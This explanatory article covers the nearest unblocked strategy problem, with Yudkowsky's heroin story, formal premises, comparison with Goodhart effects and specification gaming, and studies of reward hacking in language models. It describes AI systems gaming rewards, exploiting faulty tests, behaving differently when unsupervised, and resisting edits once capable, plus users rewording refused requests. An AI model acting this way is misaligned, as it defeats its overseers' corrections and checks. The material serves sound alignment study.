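# The nearest unblocked strategy problem: why forbidding one bad solution leaves a similar one open

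## What the problem is

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a difficulty in designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue goals. It arises when designers forbid an unwanted action that a system is taking or planning, but leave its goal unchanged. The system then searches the remaining plans, and the one that best serves the goal may closely resemble the forbidden plan and be bad for the same reason. If the designers forbid that plan too, the system may find a third. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in the 2010s on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, using an example about happiness.

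### The happiness example

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, defined in terms of states of the human brain. At first they like the results, as the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then improve the system and add computing power, so it understands more of the world and can think of more plans. One of these is to give people heroin. The programmers notice before the AI acts and add a penalty for this, measured in "utilons", the units in which the AI scores outcomes. The table gives the rest of the story and marks what changed before each new plan.

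| What has changed | Plan the AI now favours | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's options: it is more capable | Give people heroin | Subtract 100 utilons for any event classed as the AI administering heroin to humans |
| Both: there is a penalty, and the AI is slightly smarter | Give people cocaine | Go through the schedule of prohibited drugs and penalize cocaine, marijuana and the rest |
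| Both: the list is longer, and the AI is slightly smarter | Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | After some work, define a category broad enough to stop this: the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| The penalty's wording | Build an external system to administer heroin | Extend the penalty to machine systems in general |
| The penalty's wording | Pay humans to administer heroin | Extend it to all non-voluntary administration of happiness-producing drugs, by humans or AIs, then adjust it so that the AI does not try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
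| The penalty's wording | Run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily | Subtract 100 utilons for AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| The penalty's wording | Help landladies take out the garbage again | Nothing, since all seems well |
| The AI's options: it is much more capable | Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies | Nothing, since they can no longer edit the AI against its will |

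A new bad plan can evidently arise in more than one way. The external machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign each follow from a change of wording, and Yudkowsky mentions no gain in ability between them. Altering brains requires no such change, because it was never on any list and becomes the best plan once the AI can think of it. The psychiatric hospitals show that a prohibition can also be too wide. A category that covers hired strangers with syringes also covers nurses, so an AI that loses points for every such injection has a reason to stop the nurses too.

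Yudkowsky assumes the programmers are very lucky. They manage to give the AI the goal they intended, which is hard, and they can see its plans in time. Until the last step, the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing its goal, although it would have a reason to do both. He allows that the story might end without disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections indefinitely, but he would not want to rely on that, or to start from "maximize happiness" with a list of exceptions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the page, agreed with the basic view. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system that maximizes a goal minus some ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". The example is therefore best read as a simplified case that isolates one mechanism, not as a forecast of how a laboratory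 would try to make people happy.

### The general pattern

Yudkowsky also gives the pattern in symbols. On round $i$ the AI has preferences $U_i$, a function that assigns a score to each possible outcome. The best result it can attain under those preferences is the optimum $X_i$, and the humans find $X_i$ undesirable. They devise a penalty $P_i$ that is meant to exclude the undesirable part of the AI's options, and they add it to the old function:

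$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is negative for anything in the class that the humans described and zero for everything else. Under $U_{i+1}$ the AI settles on a new optimum, $X_i^*$, which seems acceptable. Then its range of options expands, and the optimum moves to $X_{i+1}$, which is very similar to $X_i$ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty $P_i$. The humans now need another penalty, $P_{i+1}$, and so on.

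The formula includes a quiet period, $X_i^*$, between one bad plan and the next. In the story this period is sometimes missing, as when the AI goes straight from the external machine to the paid humans. An immediate failure like that is a nuisance, but the programmers see it. A patch that holds for a while is harder to judge because it passes every test anyone can run on the present system and fails only when the system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky thinks that whatever designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

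To illustrate the step from $X_i$ to $X_{i+1}$, suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and funny jokes at 10. The programmers subtract 100 from heroin's score, leaving it at −10, so the AI chooses cocaine. It picks the highest remaining score without looking for something similar to heroin. Cocaine scores highly because it has many of the same effects on the brain. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the general reason. The AI was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly, and other high-scoring behaviours are likely to be similar to it.

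The next-best option is likely, but not certain, to resemble the forbidden one. Yudkowsky writes in his definition that it "may be" a very similar one. If jokes had scored 89, the same penalty would have done what the programmers wanted. Whether close substitutes exist, and whether anyone can list them beforehand, depends on the domain and on how the system searches it.

### The basic terms

The happiness function in the story is a *goal specification*, the written, coded or trained criterion by which a system ranks its options. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for the options that score highest on such a criterion. It need not be a thinking agent; a program that tries thousands of delivery routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer. An optimizer's *option space* is the set of strategies it can generate and carry out with its present capabilities. Heroin was physically available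 from the start of Yudkowsky's story, but administering it entered the AI's option space only when the AI became able to generate that strategy.

Designers seldom manage to write down everything they want, so the system usually optimizes a *proxy objective*, a criterion that stands in for their real aims and differs from them somewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes experiments where the difference is deliberate. In a simulation of pandemic policy, one proxy differs from the true criterion only in that its penalty for critical cases is 20 times too low. More often, the proxy leaves things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a robot whose objective counts only some of the attributes that people care about, and derives conditions under which continued optimization makes people's actual utility arbitrarily low. Happiness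 measured in brain states is also an incomplete proxy, since it leaves out consent, for example, and what people do with their lives.

A *patch*, in the sense used here, is a prohibition that designers add to a goal specification after they have seen or foreseen an unwanted behaviour, with the goal otherwise unchanged. It can take two forms. A *constraint* removes options from consideration whatever their score. A *penalty term* subtracts a finite amount from the score of every option in a described class, and a good enough option can therefore outbid it: a plan worth 250 that incurs a penalty of 100 is still worth 150, which beats cocaine at 88. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) addresses this weakness directly. It proposes to penalize an AI for having a large effect on the world and writes the whole objective as

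$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the active goal, such as curing cancer, $R$ measures the AI's impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters relative to the goal. To keep the AI from accepting a large $R$ in exchange for a large gain in $u$, the proposal puts an upper bound on $u$ and makes a score near that bound fairly easy to reach. $R$ has no bound.

No score is high enough to override a hard constraint. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares ways of limiting optimization in current AI systems, observes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than softer pressure does, but that what any such limit guarantees depends on the quantity it controls. The second point matters more for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Both a ban and a penalty require someone to describe the class of forbidden options, and any option outside that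 description keeps its full score. An absolute ban on heroin therefore leaves cocaine's score at 88, just as the penalty did.

Designers keep the troublesome goal because prohibitions alone give a system nothing to do. *RLVP* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding and penalizing its behaviour. With a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run, because the system learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. The paper recommends using the outcome reward to drive the task and the penalty to steer it. Its best results, high task success with almost no violations, also required credit for compliant behaviour and demonstrations of it to start from. A penalty can work well in this combination, but the reward that makes the system useful has to stay, and so does whatever made the unwanted plan attractive.

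### Where the name comes from

Yudkowsky and several others wrote Arbital's AI articles in about 2015–2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. Arbital's owners discontinued the project in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, and by February 2025 its articles had moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that published much of the early writing on AI alignment. The revision history there includes an older name for the problem, "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", and an older definition, in which a programmer tries to exclude a class of bad solutions but fails because the solution found is "not technically an X" yet shares some of X's undesirable features. In that version, the heroin story was about a "neutral genie", which obeys the literal definitions in its instructions and neither loves nor hates anyone, to rule out the idea that the system secretly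 wants the bad outcome. Armstrong's post shortened the later name to NUS and replaced the drug example with one about a cleaning robot that breaks vases of one colour after another. He was mainly interested in whether an AI could learn the rule behind its patches. In a later comment he wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, without saying which part he had rejected.

### Patch resistance

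Yudkowsky treats the problem as one of a broader class of patch-resistant problems. In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, he explains that calling a problem patch-resistant means the speaker thinks most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and will "just regenerate it somewhere else". People can disagree about whether a problem is patch-resistant, and the term doesn't mean that the problem is unsolvable. An earlier wording, in the revision history on LessWrong, made the judgement relative to the state of the art. Under that wording, someone could believe that a goal system covering everything people value is possible and would remove most of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but still call the problem patch-resistant as long as nobody yet knows how to build such a system.

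Yudkowsky compares this to an earlier problem that AI researchers did solve. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which also sets off alarms. Researchers who represented knowledge in formal logic tried to capture this with increasingly intricate rules, but kept needing new exceptions. Causal models such as Bayesian networks, which represent how events make one another more or less probable, later gave the right inferences compactly. The exceptions had multiplied because the logical rules could not express the structure of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks human values have no comparably compact structure, however.

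He traces alleged cases of patch resistance to two main sources. One is *instrumental incentives*, which are reasons to do something because it helps to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. For example, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so a rule against one way of avoiding shutdown doesn't remove the reason to avoid it. The other source is the complexity of what people value. If it would take a lot of information to fully describe a good outcome, the outcome that maximizes a simple substitute for that description will almost certainly be a different one.

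Yudkowsky illustrates the second source with an AI that tries to increase smiling, because smiling goes along with happiness. It proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. Its designers switch the target to the brain states that usually produce smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic modification. They explain that people should experience the kinds of events that naturally cause happiness, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. Each change still leads to a bad optimum, but only the exclusion of drugs is a patch in the strict sense. The other changes replace or reinterpret the goal.

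The heroin story is mostly an example of this second source. The AI ranks heroin highly because its goal measures so little of what people want, not because it needs anyone to take heroin to gain power or survive. Instrumental incentives play a part at the end, when the AI has become capable enough to keep the programmers from changing its goal. From then on, they cannot add another patch even if they know exactly what it should forbid.

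## The argument, premise by premise

The heroin story makes the argument easy to follow, but it leaves several assumptions unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system searches among options and ranks them by their predicted consequences or by a score.
2. The domain is rich, so nobody can list or check every relevant option.
3. The designers cannot state exactly what they value in that domain, so the system ranks options by something else.
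4. Whatever made the forbidden option score well also makes some similar options score well.
5. The patch leaves that source of high scores in place.

If all five premises hold, the best option the patch still permits is likely to resemble the forbidden one and to be bad for the same reason.

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky lists the premises about search, richness and value as preconditions and leaves the other two implicit. The premise that similar options score well appears only in his account of search, where he notes that a search blocked at one option may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. The premise that the source of high scores survives the patch follows from his formula, in which the AI's new preferences are its old ones plus a penalty.

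### Removing one premise at a time

To see whether the argument needs a premise, we can imagine a case where that premise is false and ask whether the problem goes away.

One premise is that the system searches for options. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes a consequentialist reasoner as one that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. A telephone menu that plays recorded answers doesn't do this. If the company deletes a recording that gives bad advice, callers who press that key hear silence, and the menu doesn't look for another recording with the same effect. But a system can meet Yudkowsky's precondition without forecasting. An older wording in the revision history on LessWrong also covers "a bounded maximizer", which looks for the best option it can find with limited resources, and any other search that can arrive at a similar option by the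 same criterion. This includes blind trial and error if something keeps the trials that score well.

Yudkowsky tests the richness premise with tic-tac-toe. Suppose the designers don't want a program to play in the centre. They can forbid the centre, examine the other eight squares, and be certain that none of them works almost like the centre without counting as the centre. The centre lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two. If the designers decided that corners were too similar, they could forbid those four squares as well and be finished.

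This works only for what Yudkowsky calls "logical" tic-tac-toe. In *Logical game*, he defines a logical game as one reduced to its mathematical structure, as if the universe contained only the board and the players. A player at a real table has many other ways to win. For chess, Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing the opponent with candy, drugging the opponent, switching pieces when the opponent looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A rule against switching pieces would leave the other methods available.

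The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and that its known workings don't let us easily rule out particular events. Both conditions are relative to human intelligence. The entry ranks examples from logical tic-tac-toe, the narrowest, to the real world, the richest. It ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical go, because even a very simple game becomes hard to contain once the players have bodies and surroundings.

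The tic-tac-toe case doesn't completely isolate richness, however, because it also removes the premise about value. With only nine squares, the designers can label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and together the labels specify exactly what they want.

Yudkowsky says logical chess isn't a rich domain, because its rules limit what can happen, but it still has far more lines of play than anyone can check. People often can't tell which move wins, but they can give a program an exact definition of which final positions count as a win. Yudkowsky argues that this spares the designers from endlessly patching the definition of good play. A strange-looking move that leads to a forced win is a good move, so if the designers forbid it and the program finds a similar move that also wins, they have no reason to object.

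Yudkowsky then imagines a very early chess program that tries to choose moves by their consequences but does it badly. For strange reasons, it keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the reasons are, but a scoring mistake could be one. A program that can't calculate to the end of the game has to rank positions by a rough score. If that score mistakenly awards points for the queen's distance from the centre, the program can still get those points on the left edge after the right edge is banned.

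The programmers in this chess example know exactly what winning means, but their program still finds an unwanted strategy similar to the forbidden one because it ranks its moves by a faulty proxy objective. An exact definition of success helps only if the system uses it to choose its actions. Similarly, a system might be able to describe human values very well and still rank its actions by something else.

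In the queen example, if the programmers find and delete the mistaken bonus that produces the high scores, they don't need to forbid either edge. This repairs the goal itself, so it isn't a patch. For a system with an explicit score, the fifth premise is true by definition whenever designers only patch. For a trained system it is less certain, because training a model to stop one behaviour can also change its tendency towards others.

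The remaining premise, that options similar to the best one also score well, holds if the score changes only gradually as an option changes. The switch from heroin to cocaine showed that it holds for drugs. A combination lock is an exception. If the code is 4071 and someone forbids a lock-opening program to enter it, entering 4072 won't work, because only 4071 opens the lock.

Even then, the neighbour may be harmless. Suppose a delivery program's fastest route passes a school, and its designers forbid it from using that street. The next-best route may follow a parallel street with no school and take only a minute longer. In the heroin story, by contrast, the drug's effect on the brain explains both the plan's high score and much of what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky doesn't list this overlap among his preconditions, but the argument depends on it. A patch has a good chance of working when an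 option scores well for one reason and is bad for another.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises can support conclusions of different strength. The weak one is that some patches fail in this way. It requires only that the designers missed one suitable neighbour, and the queen example shows how that can happen.

Yudkowsky also argues that designers cannot eliminate the bad options with one instruction, several patches, or a set of human-labelled examples. He infers that the problem "will recur incrementally each time a patch is attempted" and the option space then widens, which would mean that patching fails whenever capability grows.

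The strong conclusion needs an assumption that the five premises don't contain, which is that each increase in capability adds at least one bad option that no patch covers and that scores higher than every acceptable option. Yudkowsky supports this by pointing to the complexity of human values, which he thinks a set of human-made examples would be unlikely to cover. But this doesn't show that the next increase will cause a failure, because even a large gap in the patches does no harm if the system's new abilities add no options that fall in it, or if an acceptable option still scores best.

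A position between the two is that the outcome depends on whether patches reduce the remaining risk faster than new capabilities add to it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each increase in capability has an independent 20% chance of exposing a bad option that the patches miss. Any single increase will probably be safe, but after ten of them the chance of at least one failure is about 89%. If the chance instead halves each time, to 10%, then 5% and so on, the total chance of ever seeing a failure is only about 35%.

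Yudkowsky's practical concern is that developers' short-term incentives to make today's system work and remove its visible problems will not produce systems that remain safe after large gains in capability. This concern doesn't require failure every time. A single failure could be enough to confirm it if the system can already resist correction when the failure occurs.

### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

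Christiano accepted the reasoning but questioned what it counts against. In his comments on the Arbital article, he treats the problem as a reason to reject particular approaches, in this case building an AI that pursues an explicit and directly defined goal, because they lead to an unacceptable result. Christiano tends to say that he doesn't expect such a difficulty to be a problem, because any design that suffers from it is probably unworkable for many other reasons. Yudkowsky tends to call the same difficulty serious. Christiano wasn't sure they disagreed about anything except wording.

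He suggested that he and Yudkowsky might disagree about people. He expected reasonable researchers mostly to explore workable designs, or designs with subtle flaws, and he thought Yudkowsky perhaps doubted that such researchers existed. He also suggested, charitably, that researchers who dismiss the problem may believe that sophisticated AI systems won't have explicitly represented goals. He thought that if people want something they can't explicitly define, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined. Adding exceptions to a goal is only one way to make an ad hoc proxy for human values, and he didn't find such proxies promising in general.

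Yudkowsky replied by identifying a sharper disagreement over the premise about search, namely whether the relevant advanced agents will be consequentialists or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He guessed that Christiano would say no and point to approval agents, which are designed to take the actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also turn out to maximize something once someone specified their architecture in more detail. He then promised to clarify in the article when the problem arises, and its list of preconditions now covers this.

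Christiano conceded that the problem is real for a system that maximizes an explicit goal, and Yudkowsky conceded that the argument is conditional and doesn't apply to every possible AI. Yudkowsky's reply did not claim that anyone sensible would deliberately build a system to "maximize X except by Y".

Their dispute therefore depends on whether the first premise applies to the alternatives. If an approval agent searches a rich domain for whatever earns the highest rating, it maximizes the rating instead of an explicit goal. An overseer who rejects one manipulative plan may then receive another whose manipulation is harder to notice. The argument is much weaker if the agent only imitates actions that people have already approved. Christiano's objection is strong against the literal design in the heroin story, but it doesn't settle what happens in designs where the maximization is hidden in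 another component.

Later practice gives each of them some support. Developers made language models useful without writing a utility function for everything people value, but they do patch the scores that they use in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes repeated patching of the environment and the reward among existing responses to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. Reasonable people evidently use patches, even if few would choose them as the whole plan for an advanced AI.

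### How far current systems meet the first premise

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of the score: a reward model trained on people's comparisons between answers, another AI that judges the answers, and a program that checks them, for example by running tests on code. Each of these is a goal specification in the sense used here, although none is a written list of human values.

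With human feedback, the standard training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r$ is the score from the reward model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Training therefore searches for high scores, but the second term penalises moving far from the model's earlier behaviour.

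The finished model may do no further search and just repeat the kinds of answer that scored well in training. Or it may compare several plans as it reasons about a new task, which makes it an optimizer itself. When developers patch the reward, the training process can find a way around the patch, but when they add an instruction to a finished model, a workaround is likely only if the model looks for one or has already learned one.

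#### The text-based gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied both stages with simple puzzles. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid environments from 2017, into text that a language model can read. At each step the model chooses to go up, down, left or right. Five of the environments have two scores. Training can use the *observed reward*, while the *hidden reward* measures what the designers want.

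They first tested four models without any training on the puzzles, over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid, the model's own symbol and the available moves, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Two of the environments give the clearest results. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile where the model is punished only if a supervisor is present, but the designers want it to avoid the tile either way. In Boat Race, the model earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps of the track.

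| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

All four models preferred the short path in Absent Supervisor, whether or not the supervisor was there. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile to collect points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the highest possible hidden reward.

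These results alone are weak evidence that the models were searching for reward, because they had to guess the task. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, which raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from −9.06 to 21.96. The missing goal therefore explains much of its failure, but it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without that instruction. A high hidden reward can also be misleading. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 because it mistook the tile that can shut it down for an item to collect.

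Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward in four of the environments. Their algorithm makes several attempts from the same starting point and strengthens the behaviour in the better ones. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to go back and forth over one arrow tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward of about 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, in a run the researchers stopped before it had fully settled.

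Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training doesn't correct the failures and that it widens the gap between observed and hidden rewards. Their figures support the second claim, but the hidden reward sometimes improved. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward was −62.5 before training and rose greatly, though it remained well below the observed reward.

They also tried to break the models' habits by giving more precise credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding more varied output. The exploration prompt delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for variety didn't eliminate the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

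In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.07 by completing laps, slightly more than the trained models got from looping, so an ideal optimizer would not have chosen the loop. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to poor exploration, since the models find a nearby reward at once and training strengthens that behaviour before any attempt completes a lap. This search is more limited than the one in the heroin story. It might still lead to a similar strategy if the loop were forbidden, because a system that explores only near its present behaviour could find another bad option before a distant good one. The experiment didn't forbid the loop, so it didn't test this. A direct test would penalize movement between those two tiles and see whether the model began to use another pair.

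#### Instructions and ordinary tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to testing a patch. They built eight settings, including coding, sales and customer service, in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In the coding tasks, one test passes only if the code gives a wrong answer, so a model that submits code passing every test has exploited the task. They then added instructions that named the exploit, such as one telling the model not to write special code for particular test cases.

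These instructions reduced the rate of exploitation in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. In the sales setting the rate fell almost to zero, but in the coding settings it fell much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues add that real developers wouldn't know every possible exploit, so the developers' instructions would probably be less effective. But the remaining cases don't necessarily show the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A model that still passes the faulty test may have found a method the instruction didn't cover, or it may have disobeyed the instruction, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

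The same study gives better evidence about the effect of training. It compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited their tasks more often afterward, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. More reasoning effort also raised the rate for all six models tested, although the error bars overlapped in three cases and the effect varied between settings. This fits the idea that stronger optimization brings current systems closer to the first premise. It could also mean that the models learned particular exploits in training, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

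Models differ widely in how often they exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The zero rate shows that a capable model need not take every shortcut available to it, though results on one set of tasks don't prove that a model never searches for exploits.

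Reinforcement learning does not always find the shortcuts, either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce reward hacking in coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Under many variations of training, the models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. The gridworld results may differ because the exploit there is easier to stumble on. Stepping back and forth takes two moves, whereas finding a flaw in a coding test may require a deliberate search. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has tried it, so a patch may appear to work as long as the model almost never attempts the next exploit.

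## How it differs from Goodhart effects and specification gaming

The gridworld models that stepped back and forth over one arrow tile earned points without doing what their designers wanted. But nobody had forbidden them anything, so this isn't an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, even though both result from a faulty score. Researchers have several other overlapping terms for failures like this.

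### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in work on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually say, more loosely, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on LessWrong, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants then arrange the balance sheets to show the largest reserves that the definition allows, so regulators learn less from the figure about which banks are stable.

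Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They describe four variants:

- **Regressional:** choosing the options that measure highest also favours options whose measurement error happened to be positive.
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes the measure to extreme values, where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.
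- **Causal:** the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises the pupils' marks and they learn nothing.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the measure, as in the story, perhaps untrue, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

### Specification gaming

Goodhart's law concerns a measure, whereas specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

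An unexpected solution isn't always gaming. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with Move 37 in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was welcome because it helped the program win, which was its objective. Krakovna and colleagues place such surprises on a spectrum with the flipped block and say there is no objective way to separate the two.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming, and Wang and colleagues call the two terms synonymous or closely related. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* quotes a strict formal definition, under which two reward functions are a hackable pair if some change of behaviour raises the expected score on one and lowers it on the other. *AI Finds A Way* also distinguishes cases by what designers need to fix. They need to revise the reward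 if it is wrong, but repair the environment if the reward is reasonable and a bug lets the system skip the challenge. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimization to select extreme solutions. According to the Alignment Forum's *Edge instantiation*, when people try to formalize what they want, the highest-scoring option will usually lie at an edge of what is possible and look to them like a very strange example of what they wanted, or not an example at all. An AI that has to produce as many smiling faces as it can would do best by making them the size of molecules, because smaller faces leave room for more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the general reason. Maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features, such as the size of the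 faces in this example, to extreme values.

Capping the score doesn't necessarily help. In the article's example, an AI has to fill a cauldron and gets full marks for four buckets of water, with nothing extra for more. If four buckets give it a 99.9% chance of success, it may still build helpers to keep refilling the cauldron, because that raises the chance to 99.99%.

Specification gaming needn't involve an extreme solution. In one case, flipping a Lego block was enough to earn the reward, and a flipped block is in an ordinary position.

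### What is peculiar to the nearest unblocked strategy

A system can show any of these failures the first time it runs. The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises only after someone adds a prohibition, because it concerns what the system does next. It therefore describes a sequence of bad options, and it predicts that the next one will be close to the last, just outside the boundary the designers drew. Goodhart's law doesn't predict where the next bad option will be, and edge instantiation does so only vaguely, since a large option space has many edges.

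The cauldron example illustrates both ideas. Suppose the AI first plans to flood the workplace, and the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It then builds small helper machines, which requires moving less than 50 kilograms. The helpers build more helpers, and together they flood the workplace. *Edge instantiation* describes this as a case of the nearest unblocked strategy, under the older name. The new plan is extreme, and its effect closely resembles the old one's.

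A system could keep finding terrible extremes after every correction without ever choosing a plan close to the one just blocked. In Arbital's smiling example, the metal pins and the heroin are both extreme plans, but they have little else in common. The later step from heroin to genes that make the brain produce its own opiates fits the term "nearest unblocked strategy" much better, because both plans do almost the same thing to the brain.

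### Some hard cases

A boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) helps show how these problems differ. OpenAI trained it on CoastRunners, a computer game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, human feedback and experience of similar games as remedies. It didn't suggest banning the lagoon, so the second row of the table is a hypothetical continuation.

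| Case | Nearest unblocked strategy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles in the lagoon, and nobody has patched its goal | No | This is specification gaming. There is no prohibition for the new behaviour to avoid. |
| The designers forbid circling in the lagoon, and the boat circles around targets elsewhere | Yes | The new loop resembles the old one and is bad for the same reason: the boat collects points and doesn't race. |
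| A coach forbids a chess player one good move, and the player makes another good move | No | The player has found a close substitute, but nothing is wrong with it. |
| A noisy test selects job candidates who had a lucky day | No | This is regressional Goodhart. The employer has forbidden nothing, and the candidates needn't have done anything to exploit the test. |
| A chatbot refuses a dangerous request, and the user rewords it until the chatbot complies | Yes, with the user as the optimizer | The user searches for a permitted request with the same harmful result. It is also close to adversarial Goodhart, since the user has different goals from the designers. |

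The last row is debatable. In the heroin story, designers patch the goal of the system that does the searching. Here they patch the chatbot, but the user does the searching. Designers can't remove the user's motive by repairing a goal specification, so one of the better remedies for the original problem is unavailable.

The noisy test can become a harder case if someone adds a prohibition. *Goodhart's Curse* describes ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and our estimates of those are typically off by about $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about 90% of the time. If we forbid that action and choose again from the same estimates, there is about a two-in-three chance of getting another of the bad five. Both choices are bad because their estimates are unreliable,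 but the actions needn't be similar in any other way. The sensible response here is to measure again, or to distrust high estimates with large uncertainty, rather than to widen the ban.

### How the notions combine

Typically, the first bad option scores well because the proxy differs from the real goal, and the patch moves the system to another option that exploits the same difference. *Goodhart's Curse* describes the first step. If an AI maximizes a proxy $U$ for people's true values $V$, a powerful search will tend to find options where $U$ is much higher than $V$, because options that the proxy overrates are more likely to rank highest.

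A small model from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this concrete. Suppose people value happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, so that true utility is $x + y$. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the condition

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If an optimizer maximizes only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 of each is then worse off, because its total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

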